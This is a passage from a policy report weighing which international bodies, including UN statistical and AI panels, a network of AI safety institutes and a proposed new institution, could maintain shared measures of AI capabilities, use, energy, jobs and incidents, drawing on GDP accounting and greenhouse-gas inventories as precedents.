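The UN Statistical Commission has the best claim to decide what countries should count. National statistical offices would carry out the surveys, and they can often require firms to reply, protect the answers by law and link them with payroll records. No AI company or safety institute can do that for a whole economy. But the Commission is slow, depends on other organisations to do the drafting, and can't make a poor country pay for a new survey.

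### The UN Panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN Panel has global standing, but its mandate is limited to assessing existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The General Assembly appointed its members for three years. They serve in a personal capacity and may not take instructions from governments, and their work must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The Assembly also restricted the Panel to non-military matters, so a count of AI incidents under its authority would exclude those involving weapons.

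The Panel presents its annual report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting of governments and others that first took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports UN Secretary-General António Guterres as saying that 111 of the participating countries had never joined a discussion on AI before. The OECD and the Network can't match that reach. Governments can also respond to the Panel through the Dialogue, since the Panel takes the Dialogue's outcomes into account and is open to new tasks from member states.

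Governments could use this arrangement to review indicators. Each year the Panel could identify which measures had become misleading and which effects still had no measure, and the Dialogue could ask another body to act. The Panel would be a poor choice to run the indicators itself because it has no network of data collectors and its members' terms are much shorter than a useful time series. Its first report also relied on contributions from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic donor.

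In that report, the United Nations panel calls SC 42, IEEE, the OECD's partnership and the institutes' network "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and describes a UN platform as a promising option. The criticism is fair, but it concerns where developers, governments and scientists should hold a continuing dialogue. It doesn't show that those bodies would be bad at maintaining measures, where a narrow focus can help.

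### The Network

The Network is by far the strongest candidate to maintain measures of capability, mainly because its members have access to AI systems. They also work quickly enough to revise a test while the models it covers are still in use.

The Network is a much weaker choice for measuring societal effects. Its members have more expertise in computer science and security than in labour economics or public health, and China, India and Brazil are not members. Its work also depends on ten governments continuing to fund their institutes and to agree on their purpose. The Network changed its name and emphasis after about a year, and such a change would be awkward for a body maintaining a 20-year series of measurements.

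### What leaders proposed in late 2026

Norway and Finland published their call for control of frontier AI on 21 September. In the text from the President of the Republic of Finland, the two countries ask companies for mandatory tests before release and for independent evaluation, with enough access for evaluators to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate common standards and give every region access to trusted evaluation. Under the proposal, UN members would explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses "capability thresholds".

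Such thresholds would need agreed tests. The two institutes in the earlier example scored the same model at 60 and 77.5 percent, so with a threshold of 70 percent they would disagree about whether states should meet. The call therefore makes the Network's work on methods more important. It doesn't include measures of employment, wellbeing or environmental damage.

Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed at the launch. The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India were not among them. Only five of the Network's ten members signed then: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU, through the Commission's president. By 2 November about 30 countries had signed, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026).

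So far, the follow-up has produced mostly meetings rather than measures. Singapore proposed an incident-reporting pilot at the October leaders' meeting, which ended with plans for expert talks. Norway will make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Norway has also started working with the United Kingdom, which was not on the first list. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the two governments say they will explore closer cooperation between UK AISI and AI Norway, including on testing, and look for ways to strengthen international standards. The statement creates no legal obligations and does not name any indicators.

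Guterres made a broader appeal on 23 November, at the close of a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados. He urged countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, and called for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and help for countries that can't yet apply them. 谭's Chinese-language report, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (2026), adds that he wanted comparable evaluations and common terminology. Of the three initiatives, this comes closest to requesting shared measures, though they would cover risk and not AI's wider effects.

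Guterres invited all UN members to start talks, so there is no list of signatories to show who supports the idea. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, and his successor will have to keep the talks moving. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said that the summit had heeded the September call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*. France, however, has been gathering signatures for a separate Paris Call, and President Macron told the summit that 18 heads of state and government supported it. Governments that agree common testing is needed may still spend 2027 deciding where to discuss it.

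### The case for a new institution

A new institution could have a legal right to company records, which no existing international body has. If its members agreed, it could require every large developer to report the same figures on use, energy and faults, and send inspectors to check them. It could also combine data from several companies without revealing any company's figures to its competitors.

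That power would depend on which countries joined. The UN Panel cites estimates that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers, and China 15 percent. If neither joined, the institution's members would host about a tenth of that computing power. They could still make reporting a condition of selling AI in their markets, as the EU does for some risks, but a developer might respond by withdrawing its best products from smaller markets.

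An institution that exists to stop dangerous models could also neglect slower effects. Its staff would naturally put a possible loss of control ahead of a survey of office workers. The September proposal fits this pattern, because a gradual fall in graduate hiring has no obvious point that would prompt an urgent meeting, as a capability threshold does. Governments would have to include societal effects in the mandate from the start and protect the budget for measuring them.

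### The precedent of the national accounts

Five organisations jointly maintain the international rules for calculating GDP: the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank, the OECD and the European Commission, through its statistical office Eurostat. Their working group coordinates research. Experts and countries comment on drafts, and the UN Statistical Commission endorses the result. National offices then produce the figures.

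This arrangement has prevented the five from publishing rival definitions of GDP. It also handles revisions well. The 2008 edition began to treat research and development as investment. The United States adopted the change in 2013, which raised its measured GDP for 2012 by about 2.5 percent. American statisticians restated the figures back to 1929, so the economy didn't appear to jump in the year of the change. AI indicators will also need their past figures restated whenever a definition widens.

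The timetable is less encouraging, because the last three editions came out in 1993, 2008 and 2025, and a definition of AI written in 2008 would have been outdated by 2025. The working group can clarify the rules between editions, and a similar approach could work for AI. Governments could agree on a stable core definition of AI use, such as "deliberate use at work in the past two weeks", and let a small group update the list of example products every year.

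The five organisations also have strong reasons to continue this work. The IMF needs GDP figures to monitor economies, and the EU uses national income to calculate what its members pay into the budget. AI indicators have no comparable use yet. Guterres has proposed a global fund to help countries build AI capacity. If the fund allocated money according to a shared indicator, governments would take that indicator more seriously.

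Those reporting AI data would have more reason to distort it if more money depended on the results. Greece sharply revised its deficit figures in 2009 after years of unreliable reporting, even though EU rules already defined a deficit. The EU then gave Eurostat stronger powers to audit the underlying data. A body that maintains AI measures could begin without such powers while little money depends on the results, but it would need them later.

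### The precedent of greenhouse-gas inventories

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, maintains methods that countries use to estimate their greenhouse-gas emissions. The basic calculation is simple:

emissions = amount of an activity × emissions per unit of that activity

A country with little data can estimate its emissions from coal by multiplying the amount it burns by a standard IPCC factor. One with better data can use its own factor, and one with excellent data can use detailed models or measurements. These options are called tiers, and they let nearly every country take part without holding the best-equipped ones back. The method transfers easily to AI's electricity use. If people in a country send 20 billion prompts a year and the standard factor is 0.3 watt-hours per prompt, the first estimate is 6 gigawatt-hours. Later the country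 could replace the standard factor with figures for the AI models its residents use, and eventually with readings from data centres.

The IPCC maintains the method for national greenhouse gas inventories, governments report their inventories under the UN climate treaties, and separate teams of experts review the reports. This lets the IPCC's scientists improve the method without having to accuse a government of cheating. An equivalent system for AI would have one body maintain the method and others handle reporting and review.

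The UN Panel on AI resembles the IPCC, but its experts do not need governments to approve their reports. Governments are the IPCC's members and formally accept its method reports, which makes the reports slow to write but hard for governments to reject later. The AI Panel produced its first report about three months after its first meeting, but a government could ignore any Panel method it disliked.

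Agreement on a method doesn't guarantee quick use either. The IPCC completed its main current guidelines in 2006, but the climate treaty didn't require developed countries to use them until 2015. That delay is tolerable for coal, because a tonne of it releases about as much carbon dioxide as it did nine years earlier. The energy used per AI prompt could change several times in one year, so a standard factor for AI would need an annual update.

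The precedent is much weaker for social effects because they have no stable factor. A tonne of the same coal has nearly the same effect in Denmark as in the United States, but the same AI system may affect jobs differently in the two countries. Multiplying the number of AI users by a standard number of jobs lost per user would produce a precise figure with little meaning. Countries would have to measure these effects directly, which is closer to how they compile the national accounts.

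### Dividing the work

The argument for a single maintaining body is that it would be clearly accountable for the measures. It could use the same definition of AI in all of them, notice gaps between them and publish everything in one place. If several bodies shared the work, each could assume that another was handling the difficult measures. No organisation is now specifically responsible for measuring how chatbots affect civic participation, and dividing the work could easily leave that measure without an owner.

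Even so, dividing the work suits the measures better because they require very different skills and legal powers. Some laboratories can test a model for hacking ability and statistical offices can use payroll records, but neither can do both. Both precedents also separate the people who write the rules from those who produce the figures. The table shows one possible way to do this with existing bodies.

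| Measure | Who writes the definition | Who produces the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI by people and firms | UN Statistical Commission, from OECD and ITU drafts | National statistical offices |
| Effects on jobs and working conditions | ILO and OECD, with approval from the Commission | National offices, using surveys and payroll records |
| Energy and water | ISO, IEC and ITU | Companies, with outside audits |
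| Incidents | OECD | National agencies |
| Model capabilities | The Network | AI institutes |

The OECD, the ITU, the ILO and the UN's statisticians would not need a new treaty to set up a joint group like the one for the national accounts. The group would keep a common vocabulary, name one lead organisation for each indicator and publish a list of effects that still have no indicator. The UN Panel could review that list every year and take it to the Global Dialogue, where countries outside the OECD could object to measures that don't suit them.

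Such a group would still have no right to company data. Governments could first try to address this with national laws that require the same few figures from each large developer. If companies then gave different countries inconsistent answers, or moved their records out of reach, the case for a new institution with inspection powers would be much stronger.
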